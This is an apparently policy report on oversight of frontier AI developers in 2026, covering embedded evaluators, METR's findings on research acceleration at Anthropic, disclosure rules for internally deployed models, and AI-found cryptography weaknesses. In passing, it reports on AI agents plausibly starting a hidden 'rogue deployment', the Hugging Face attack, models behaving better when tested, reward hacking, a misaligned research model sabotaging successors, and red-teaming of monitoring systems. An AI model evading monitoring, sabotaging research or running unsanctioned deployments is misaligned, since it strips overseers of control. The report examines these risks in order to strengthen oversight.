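In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version, the company was less sure. It gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

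The public sentence was probably true. But a company chooses which figures to publish, how to round them and which doubts to mention, so it can mislead readers without writing anything false. California bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an investigator would have to know about the private figures to suspect the public sentence.

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. By searching internal files and talking to engineers over several weeks, an embedded evaluator may find tests that nobody mentioned. A visiting tester sees what the company hands over and can ask only for documents they know exist.

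Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons why testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. A model may do the most harm while its developer is using it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testers cannot find these risks by questioning the model. A model may also behave better than usual if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose in development long before such tests take place.

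### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR had already tried broader access in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it specific non-public information, including how they used those models themselves, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). xAI did not participate.

METR examined what the models could do, whether they pursued their makers' aims and how well the companies monitored them. It concluded that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This was a judgement about what could happen, but it soon gained support from the Hugging Face attack, whose first warning sign came a week after METR published the report.

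OpenAI had taken part in the study, yet its on-call staff let the tests continue in June. They may never have read the report. METR could warn the company but had no authority to make anyone act.

A study like this depends on what each company agrees to share and lets the evaluator publish. METR's later reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how much these terms can vary. For a review published on 20 October, the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The veto still matters even though Anthropic did not use it, because readers see only the reviews that a company did not block.

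For two reports published on 5 November, METR had much wider access and the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR calls this part of its general approach to transparency. An evaluator with this right can stop a company from hiding the fact that it made redactions, even if it may be unable to prevent them.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

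Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says these evaluators should verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". That month, both companies also signed the White House Accord, which promises external audits.

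Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the material and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), METR's team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

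OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four assessors and a different task for each:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
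- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its scoring instead of doing the task.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares the terms. The OpenAI terms come mostly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and the passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

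| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company equipment, a workspace and most of the tools that Anthropic's own risk team uses | Selected models, training records and monitoring data, depending on the task |
| Staff | Six METR employees | Six from Apollo; OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team |
| Scope | METR's risk assessments, with continuing access | One agreed task for each assessor |
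| Talking to employees | About 15 interviews in the first assessment | Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement to talk to anyone not approved in advance |
| Redaction rights | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot block a report | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Publication delay | METR published its first findings a week after the assessment ended | OpenAI sees Transluce's report in advance and can ask assessors to delay publication |
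| Payment | None for the first assessment, apart from free use of models | None for Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Ending | Anthropic can withdraw access, since no law requires it | Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months; OpenAI decides whether to extend access |

OpenAI's assessors have much less freedom to investigate. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. She values talking to employees because they "tell you what you're missing". An assessor limited to an agreed question and approved colleagues will have trouble finding a problem that nobody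 thought to include.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment for early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and its choice of partners but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that it does not meet Altman's promise.

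OpenAI also restricts how assessors can use information from conversations. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents assessors from publishing rumors as fact. It also lets OpenAI hold back an accurate warning by refusing to confirm it, though Apollo may then tell readers that OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction on Transluce. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, it could not publish the finding.

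OpenAI's terms for evaluators are in some ways stronger than they look. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can bring it disputes about access or redactions. Transluce will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. Apollo says OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable.

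### What METR found inside Anthropic

In its first assessment under the wider access, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, and interviewed employees.

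METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was a capability index on which recent scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

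METR also reviewed what Anthropic had published on the subject in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It would have been hard to make that case from the public report alone.

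The public still cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic told METR that the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. METR published its main conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

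Anthropic had described its redaction power in October as narrow, but for this report it could redact anything not already public. The assessment began two months before the October announcement, so its terms may have been set earlier. Even a narrow rule could let a company remove a great deal to keep rivals from learning its methods, because the best evidence of how fast research is going is often the research itself.

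Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. Anthropic refused. Its head of UK and Ireland accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

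Byrne has the better argument. Anthropic says it is concerned that other AI developers would benefit, but a parliamentary committee does not develop AI. The company might reasonably worry about leaks, but it could let members read the report under supervision without giving them a copy. Commons committees can formally demand documents, though they have little practical power to punish a refusal.

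Other work inside the companies has led more directly to fixes. METR's *Updates* records that in March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. A company has more interest in learning about weaknesses in its monitoring than in publishing evidence that a model was riskier than the company had suggested.

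Outside review can change a company's published report too. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one because it expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners who work inside large banks. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury, keeps these examiners at the largest national banks. By law they can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank does not choose them and cannot dismiss them, and corruptly obstructing them is a crime. Their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, impose fines and remove executives.

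METR has none of these powers. If an examiner finds that a bank has understated its risks, the agency can make the bank raise more capital. METR can publish a finding that Anthropic has understated a risk, minus whatever Anthropic redacts, but it depends on someone with authority to act on it.

Bank examiners also owe their duty to a public authority that answers to Congress, while METR answers to its own board. METR is more open in one respect, because bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. An agency with power over a bank can act without publicity, but METR's influence depends on it.

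Bank supervision also gives reasons to worry about capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine its failures. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to banks and were afraid to speak up. One employee told him that capture had set in within three weeks.

The New York Fed assigned Carmen Segarra to Goldman Sachs in 2011, and she secretly recorded colleagues who seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The Fed fired her in 2012. She said this was because she refused to soften a critical finding. The Fed denied it, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. These cases come from one institution, and they don't establish how much of the problem came from working in the banks' offices. But the examiners had legal powers and secure access. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return has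 more reason to be polite, and METR has acknowledged that concern about future invitations influenced how it drafted the Hugging Face report.

Regulators have some ways to keep inspectors independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves its resident inspectors to another plant within seven years, and senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving before taking a job with a bank they supervised. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. AI evaluators may need to rotate much sooner than nuclear inspectors, because they work closely with a small group of researchers and many could earn more by joining that group.

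### Goodwill, numbers and trust

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has only authority that the company can revoke.

Gyges is right about authority. Expelling METR would do Anthropic some harm, because Anthropic made its promise publicly and METR could publicize the expulsion. Expulsion is therefore unlikely. A company is more likely to narrow access quietly, by taking longer to answer requests or by moving sensitive work to a system that evaluators cannot open. Transluce's plan to publish its refused requests is a good defence against this, and every embedded evaluator should insist on something similar.

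The shortage of people is harder to solve, because evaluators need to understand how models are trained and the labs are trying to hire the same people. The equivalent of two and a half employees spent eleven weeks on one question at a company that has recruited thousands. METR is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, so the same small organisation is examining both leading developers. Money does not seem to be the main constraint, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

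Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatable tests would ease the shortage because less specialised auditors could run them, leaving the experts free to investigate anything unusual. Evaluators also do not have to examine everything, because if they can pick any project without notice, staff on every project have a reason to keep honest records.

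Every outsider with access gives thieves another possible way in. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an opening left by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it spent more on security afterwards. It also limits who knows what by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Embedding evaluators in a company may be safer than the older practice of sending them material, because they work on the company's own equipment. Embedded evaluators could still be bribed or deceived, but so could the company's far more numerous employees.

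The evaluators and the people they assess also belong to the same professional and social circle. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but don't cover friendships.

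Personal ties do not guarantee a favourable verdict. METR, for example, disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and told readers how much evidence was missing. But outsiders cannot know whether a team with fewer personal ties would have been harsher, because nobody else has seen the same evidence. Companies could let a second team, from a university or an accounting firm, repeat a small part of each assessment.

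Goodfire has a commercial conflict of interest. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also notes that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests some independence. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count it as an outside check.

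### Making access a legal duty

In September, Amodei asked governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists embedded evaluators as one of five principles for a federal law, separate from testing and auditing. The other three are risk assessments, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to pace the development of frontier models. Amodei calls the plan an early outline.

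A legal duty to admit evaluators would address the complaint that a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes. It would also remove a competitive disadvantage, since a developer that admits evaluators today takes risks with its secrets that its rivals avoid. Anthropic, which has already accepted those risks, would benefit, but so would any other company that wanted to be open.

If the law only required each company to have evaluators, a company could choose a friendly organisation, give it a narrow question and replace it after a critical report. A public agency should therefore approve the evaluators and assign them to companies, and only the agency should be able to remove them. Companies could pay for the evaluators through a compulsory fee, as national banks pay for their own supervision, so that no company could withhold money from a team it disliked.

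The agency should also receive every report without redactions so that it can settle disputes about what the public may see. Anthropic now decides this for itself. Under this arrangement, Anthropic could still have asked to remove its research secrets from METR's November report, but the agency would have judged whether each passage was really a secret. The law should keep the evaluators' right to publish, because copying bank supervision too closely would make their findings confidential.

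European law already allows some of this. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can ask for access to everything the company's own employees can reach, but this power to inspect does not give it a permanent presence in the company. The AI Office also has too few safety staff to place a team the size of METR's in many companies.

### Could government programmes have residents too?

The case for embedded evaluators is at least as strong for the government's own AI programmes. An agency also chooses what to tell legislators, and the public can see even less of a classified programme than of a lab. A resident auditor at the National Security Agency could check whether officials apply the same threshold to every company's models. An auditor at the Pentagon could compare what a military contract permits with records of how soldiers use the model.

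Inspectors general already work inside their departments, but the president can dismiss them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, would be better placed, because its head serves a 15-year term and the president alone cannot remove them. Its auditors can hold security clearances. The GAO would need to hire or borrow people who understand frontier models, and should not take them from a company whose models are under review. The auditors could report in full to the relevant committees and publish a short unclassified statement each year on whether the agency had followed its own rules.

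Intelligence agencies have often resisted audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), but even when auditors have access, they may not use it. In 2008, a GAO official told senators that the office still had workspace at the National Security Agency but left it empty because Congress was not requesting any audits there.

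## Disclosing models that are used only inside the company

Companies often use new models internally well before releasing them, and they never release some models. OpenAI never meant to sell the research prototype that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development. Rules that require disclosure only at release don't cover this internal use, and evaluators such as METR can examine it only if a company gives them access.

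The most important internal use is AI research itself, and outsiders still see little of this work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that AI now "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development work (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reported two disclosures by leading labs that week about AI's growing part in building new models.

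A model that does research can affect later models. If it is misaligned or someone has tampered with it, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt its successor's training data. Automating research may also make progress faster than regulators expect. If AI took over the whole research process, each generation of models could build a more capable one, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Singer and colleagues list this among the problems California still has to address.

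### Why release is a poor trigger

Release has some advantages as a trigger for disclosure. It has a definite date, companies already write a system card for it, and customers can misuse a model only once they have it. It is also the natural time to publish what customers need to know, such as the model's intended uses.

Requiring disclosure only when a model is released works badly for risks inside the company. A developer about to launch a model will rush any document that could delay the launch, and writing it will take up its safety researchers' time. By then the model may already have caused an accident internally, or a thief may have copied it. A rule tied to release also implies that models are safe until customers get them, and regulators and staff may start to act as if that were true. A company could also avoid the rule by keeping its best model to itself.

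Legislators could make disclosure due a month after release, which would ease the rush but leave the other problems. Quarterly reports would cover all of a company's models without delaying any launch. But a company can start using a new model just after a report, so regulators may have to judge it for three months by evidence about an older one. This is acceptable if progress is gradual and companies' safeguards are strong enough for any model they are likely to train in the next six months. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, a quarterly report now covers about as much progress as a six-monthly one used to.

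An additional rule could cover any model that is much more capable than the company's public ones and that staff have used for longer than a set period. The company would describe the model in its next quarterly report, perhaps after a few months' delay to avoid revealing a planned launch. But "much more capable" is hard to define, and a company could interpret the term in its own favor without obviously breaking the rule.

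The strictest option is to require disclosure before a company starts using a model internally. Regulators would then have the information before the risk began. But the rush would just happen earlier, and companies would strongly resist describing models they have not announced. Companies also retrain and redeploy internal models so often that it may be unclear when "deployment" began.

### One model from January to July

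Suppose a model finishes training in January and narrowly fails a test of whether it can complete research projects unaided. In February it begins doing AI research inside the company. In April it passes the test with better software tools. In May the company stops having people check most of the code the model writes. The model goes on sale in July.

The table compares three rules. The second requires the company to report by the last day of each quarter. The third requires it to report within days if a model passes the test. Both give the government the details and the public a short summary.

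| Month | Inside the company | Disclosure at release | Quarterly reports | Report at a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training ends; the model just fails the test | Government and public know nothing | Government and public know nothing | Government and public know nothing |
| February | The model starts doing AI research | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| March | Staff give it more of the research | Nothing | On 31 March, the government learns what the model can do and how staff use it; the public learns that it exists | Nothing |
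| April | The model passes the test | Nothing | Nothing new | The government gets the test result; the public learns that a model has passed |
| May | People stop checking most of its code | Nothing | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| June | It helps design its successor | Nothing | On 30 June, the government learns of all three changes since March; the public gets a summary | Nothing new |
| July | The company releases it | Both read the system card | Both read the system card | Both read the system card |

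If disclosure comes only at release, the model does research for five months before any outsider hears of it. Quarterly reports shorten this delay to two months, but the government learns of the April result almost three months late. The threshold report gives much faster notice of that result, but it misses the change in May because the company changed how it used the model, and the model was no more capable. It also depends on when the company runs the test. If the company had waited until June, it would have had nothing to report in April.

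Charnock and colleagues would combine the two approaches, with a report every 90 days or whenever a company significantly changes its use of internal models, whichever comes first. In this example, the company would probably report in February, April and May. Companies would have to notice the changes themselves, though, and might rush the reports if changes came often. One remedy is to match the length of a report to the increase in risk since the last one, an idea Charnock and colleagues take from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A company with little to add could mostly reaffirm what it had already said.

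### What a report should contain

Charnock and colleagues drew up their framework because existing rules mention internal use without specifying what companies should disclose about it. They count a model as internally deployed if it does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. Kwon and Casper count only models that nobody outside the company can use. The broader definition is better for disclosure, because a model that writes training code poses much the same risk whether or not customers can also use it. A company could also avoid the narrower definition by giving a few customers access.

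The framework has 15 items in four categories.

| Category | What the company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones, for example as fine-tuned versions; scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research; the share of internal computation for running models that goes to internally deployed ones; how their abilities differ from those of public models in areas such as hacking |
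| Usage | The kinds of task they do; how long they work without human steering, from seconds to days; what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety mitigations | The safeguards in place; how the company has tried to defeat them; scores on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor the models |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for employees; which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond; how it reviews and updates its practices; roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are |

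Information about **capabilities** would help outsiders estimate how dangerous the internal models are and how quickly they are improving. If the company discloses that an internal model is a variant of a public one, outsiders can also infer what safety training it probably had. But competitors could learn the company's research strategy, or discover a new model long before its release. Charnock and colleagues suggest telling regulators first and the public after a short delay.

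Information about **usage** would show where an error could do the most damage. For example, a hidden fault in a model that generates training data can spread to later models, which is more serious than an embarrassing email drafted by a model. Disclosure could reveal valuable working methods, so Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish only a general description. OpenAI has already disclosed about this much, stating that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run.

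Disclosing a company's safety mitigations gives outsiders some assurance and lets experts look for weaknesses, but it may also help attackers or a misaligned model get around the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider methods for shaping a model's behaviour fairly safe to publish, but would share details of the monitors that catch violations only with trusted outsiders.

Information about **governance** would show whether a company has planned for serious problems, such as a model changing its own weights, and how many people control its most powerful systems. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it spent 24 hours testing Mythos Preview for misalignment before using it widely inside the company. But a company may avoid examining its own practices closely if it must publish what it finds. It may also point to a competitor's weaker rules as a reason not to improve its own.

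In several categories, Charnock and colleagues also count embarrassment and attention from regulators among the risks of disclosure. Companies want to avoid both, but they are much of the reason disclosure is useful to the public. Charnock and colleagues reply that companies benefit from finding problems early. That is often true, but OpenAI's executives reportedly knew for months that their models were weakly monitored and put the release schedule first.

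If companies will not answer all 15 questions, Charnock and colleagues would start with four: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, which safeguards are in place, and how much of the training process human experts review. The last question is probably the most useful, because the answer is a number that can change from one report to the next.

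### What the law already requires

California requires large developers to summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are usually quarterly, but according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a company can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing. Each company must also explain in its public safety framework how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Charnock and colleagues point out that New York's RAISE Act also requires confidential quarterly summaries.

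In the example above, both states could hear about the model by the end of March. But a summary of a risk assessment may contain little more than a conclusion that the risk is low. Neither law specifically requires the company to disclose how much research the model does or how much of its work people check. The company also may not count the change in May as a catastrophic risk.

The European Code of Practice has a better requirement: a model report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. However, the report is due only by release, so the AI Office would not read about the spring's research until the model's release in July. It should know by January that the model exists, because developers must notify it when a model reaches the compute threshold. If the AI Act's research exclusion covers models before release, the AI Office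 may have difficulty demanding more information.

### The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants companies to report on the automation of research. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies had "not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The groups asked for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

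In October, ARI proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) that a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers at the time. ARI had already described the idea in detail in its August blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026).

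The August blueprint gives three reasons for treating automated research separately from other risks. Automated research can speed up every other danger, including hacking and weapons. Human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so disclosure will be harder to set up later. And researchers disagree about whether automation will lead to runaway progress or stall, while the companies hold most of the evidence that could settle the question.

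The blueprint borrows its timetable from American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly reports and announce major events within days. A developer would report on its automated research every quarter and disclose any material change within four business days of discovering it. The rule would apply to companies that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

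Each report would be based on measures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI replaced, would only supplement these measures. Companies would also report what share of the AI's output people examine and whether this amounts to meaningful oversight. Oversight counts as meaningful only if people have enough time and information to judge the output, can intervene before the company uses it, and actually do intervene.

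The reports would be confidential, and the blueprint relies on FOIA exemptions to protect trade secrets in them. The public would get summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, along with a yearly government report that combines the companies' figures. The regulator could send examiners if a report raised concerns. A company would face penalties for knowingly false statements but never for a truthful disclosure alone, such as admitting that people no longer check most of its code.

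ARI's version would be stronger than California's because the regulator could act on what it learned. A separate emergency power would let officials halt internal use of a model for 72 hours, and for longer if they asked a court to extend the order. The main weakness is that the public would depend heavily on the regulator. The current administration has withheld its entire framework for reviewing models, and it could be just as unwilling to publish an alarming report on automated research. A law could reduce this risk by setting the publication date and requiring that congressional committees receive the full reports.

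### Competitors and foreign states

A company that discloses how it automates research may help others do the same, even if it publishes only a number. If a leading lab reports that half its computing power now goes to autonomous research, its rivals learn that the approach works well enough to justify the expense. Charnock and colleagues worry that the rivals would then speed up their own automation. Publishing relative figures would reduce the problem. For example, a company could set its January level at 100 and report 130 for June, which would show the trend without revealing how much computing power it has.

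Confidential reports avoid most of this, but they would put several companies' research information in one government office, making it a target for foreign spies. That is a reason to leave research methods out of the reports, since a regulator can learn how much of a company's research is done by AI without seeing the algorithms. The secrets are not safe inside the companies either. Hashim and colleagues report that security researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI and gained access to many of its algorithmic secrets.

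### Measures that companies can game

A company can improve a reported measure without improving its practices. If it must report how long its models work without human steering, it can have an employee click "continue" every hour. A company that must report the share of code that people review can tell one engineer to approve 400 changes in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. The review rate would be 100 percent, but the engineer would catch very little. ARI's test of meaningful oversight is a good response because it covers whether reviewers have enough time. Regulators could also ask how many faults the reviewers found, or plant faults and count how many the reviewers catch.

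Charnock and colleagues would average computation over the month before publication, so a company could postpone its most automated work until that month was over. An average over the whole quarter would be harder to manipulate. They also recommend public tests, but the strongest models may already score close to the maximum on these, so further progress would barely show.

Charnock and colleagues accept that reports are hard to verify without access to the models, but they think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That view seems too optimistic. Anthropic's public statement in August about how much AI had sped up its research was probably true, but it was more reassuring than the private version that METR read. Embedded evaluators could catch such wording if a law gave them the reports to check.

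### Numbers without comparison

Even honest figures can be hard to interpret. Anthropic has said that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, that AI less than doubled the speed of its research, and that AI leads more than a quarter of its research and development. All three statements could be true, because a researcher who writes code four times as fast may still have to wait days for an experiment to finish. But if one company published only its productivity gain and a competitor published only its gain in research speed, nobody could tell which had automated more.

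It is unclear which activities count as AI improving itself. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training system counts, and whether the answer changes if the agent also runs the experiments and picks the best results. Lorica raises this as a problem for a ban on self-improving AI. It is less serious for a disclosure rule, which can require companies to report each activity separately without defining where self-improvement begins.

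ARI wants the regulator to write uniform measurement rules and revise them as research methods change. Until those rules exist, a company's figures are most useful for comparison with its own earlier figures. A rise from 20 to 50 percent in one quarter, for example, would warrant questions regardless of what the company is counting.

A combined public report can also hide the company that matters most. If four developers each devote 20 percent of their computing power to autonomous research and a fifth devotes 90 percent, the average is only 34 percent. The government could publish the highest figure as well, without naming the company.

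## The December 2026 findings on internet cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or describe the methods. The case for withholding information is unusually strong here, because someone who could exploit such a weakness might read private messages or impersonate a bank's website, and the owners of the affected systems may need years to replace them.

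In the joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) posted on its website, the companies said that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately and promptly told the US government, and that they had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so no single software patch can fix them. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

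### A week of partial warnings

The NSA and two other federal agencies first made the discoveries public in a joint statement on 2 December. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its guidance, the agency told them to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

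Two days earlier, Anthropic had published an attack on different algorithms, and many people could not tell whether the warning was about that. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. He said that questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA".

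By then the rumours had spread. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies plunged and that a US official felt obliged to say people did not need to hoard food. On 2 December, the agencies could have prevented some of this confusion by saying in one sentence that the two findings were unrelated, which would have told an attacker very little.

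More details soon leaked. The New York Times reported that Anthropic had found a flaw in elliptic curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI had largely reproduced the result in November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026). Web browsers, banks and cryptocurrencies rely on this kind of cryptography. The flaw affects one version of it and could be exploited without a quantum computer, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026).

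### The findings Anthropic published

Anthropic's four papers of 30 November are about lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids of points with hundreds of dimensions and underlies the main post-quantum standards. One paper describes a quantum algorithm for attacking certain lattices with a repeating structure, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The algorithm runs in "quasi-polynomial" time, so the work needed to break a longer key grows much more slowly than it would with an exponential attack.

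Outsiders could check these results because Anthropic supplied proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify that a theorem follows from its assumptions. But *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a blog post about earlier findings, points out that human experts often still have to check how the theorem is worded. They also have to judge what it means for real systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, although it expects the attack to improve. NIST also examined the results and said it remained confident in its standards.

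Publishing was fairly safe because nobody has a quantum computer that could run the attack against a real system. The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser describes the necessary resources as being of "astronomical proportions" (Goldwasser, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Anthropic had made a similar choice in July with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

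Anthropic seems to publish an attack unless it threatens systems that people depend on now. The policy is sensible, but outsiders can check how the company applies it only in the cases it publishes.

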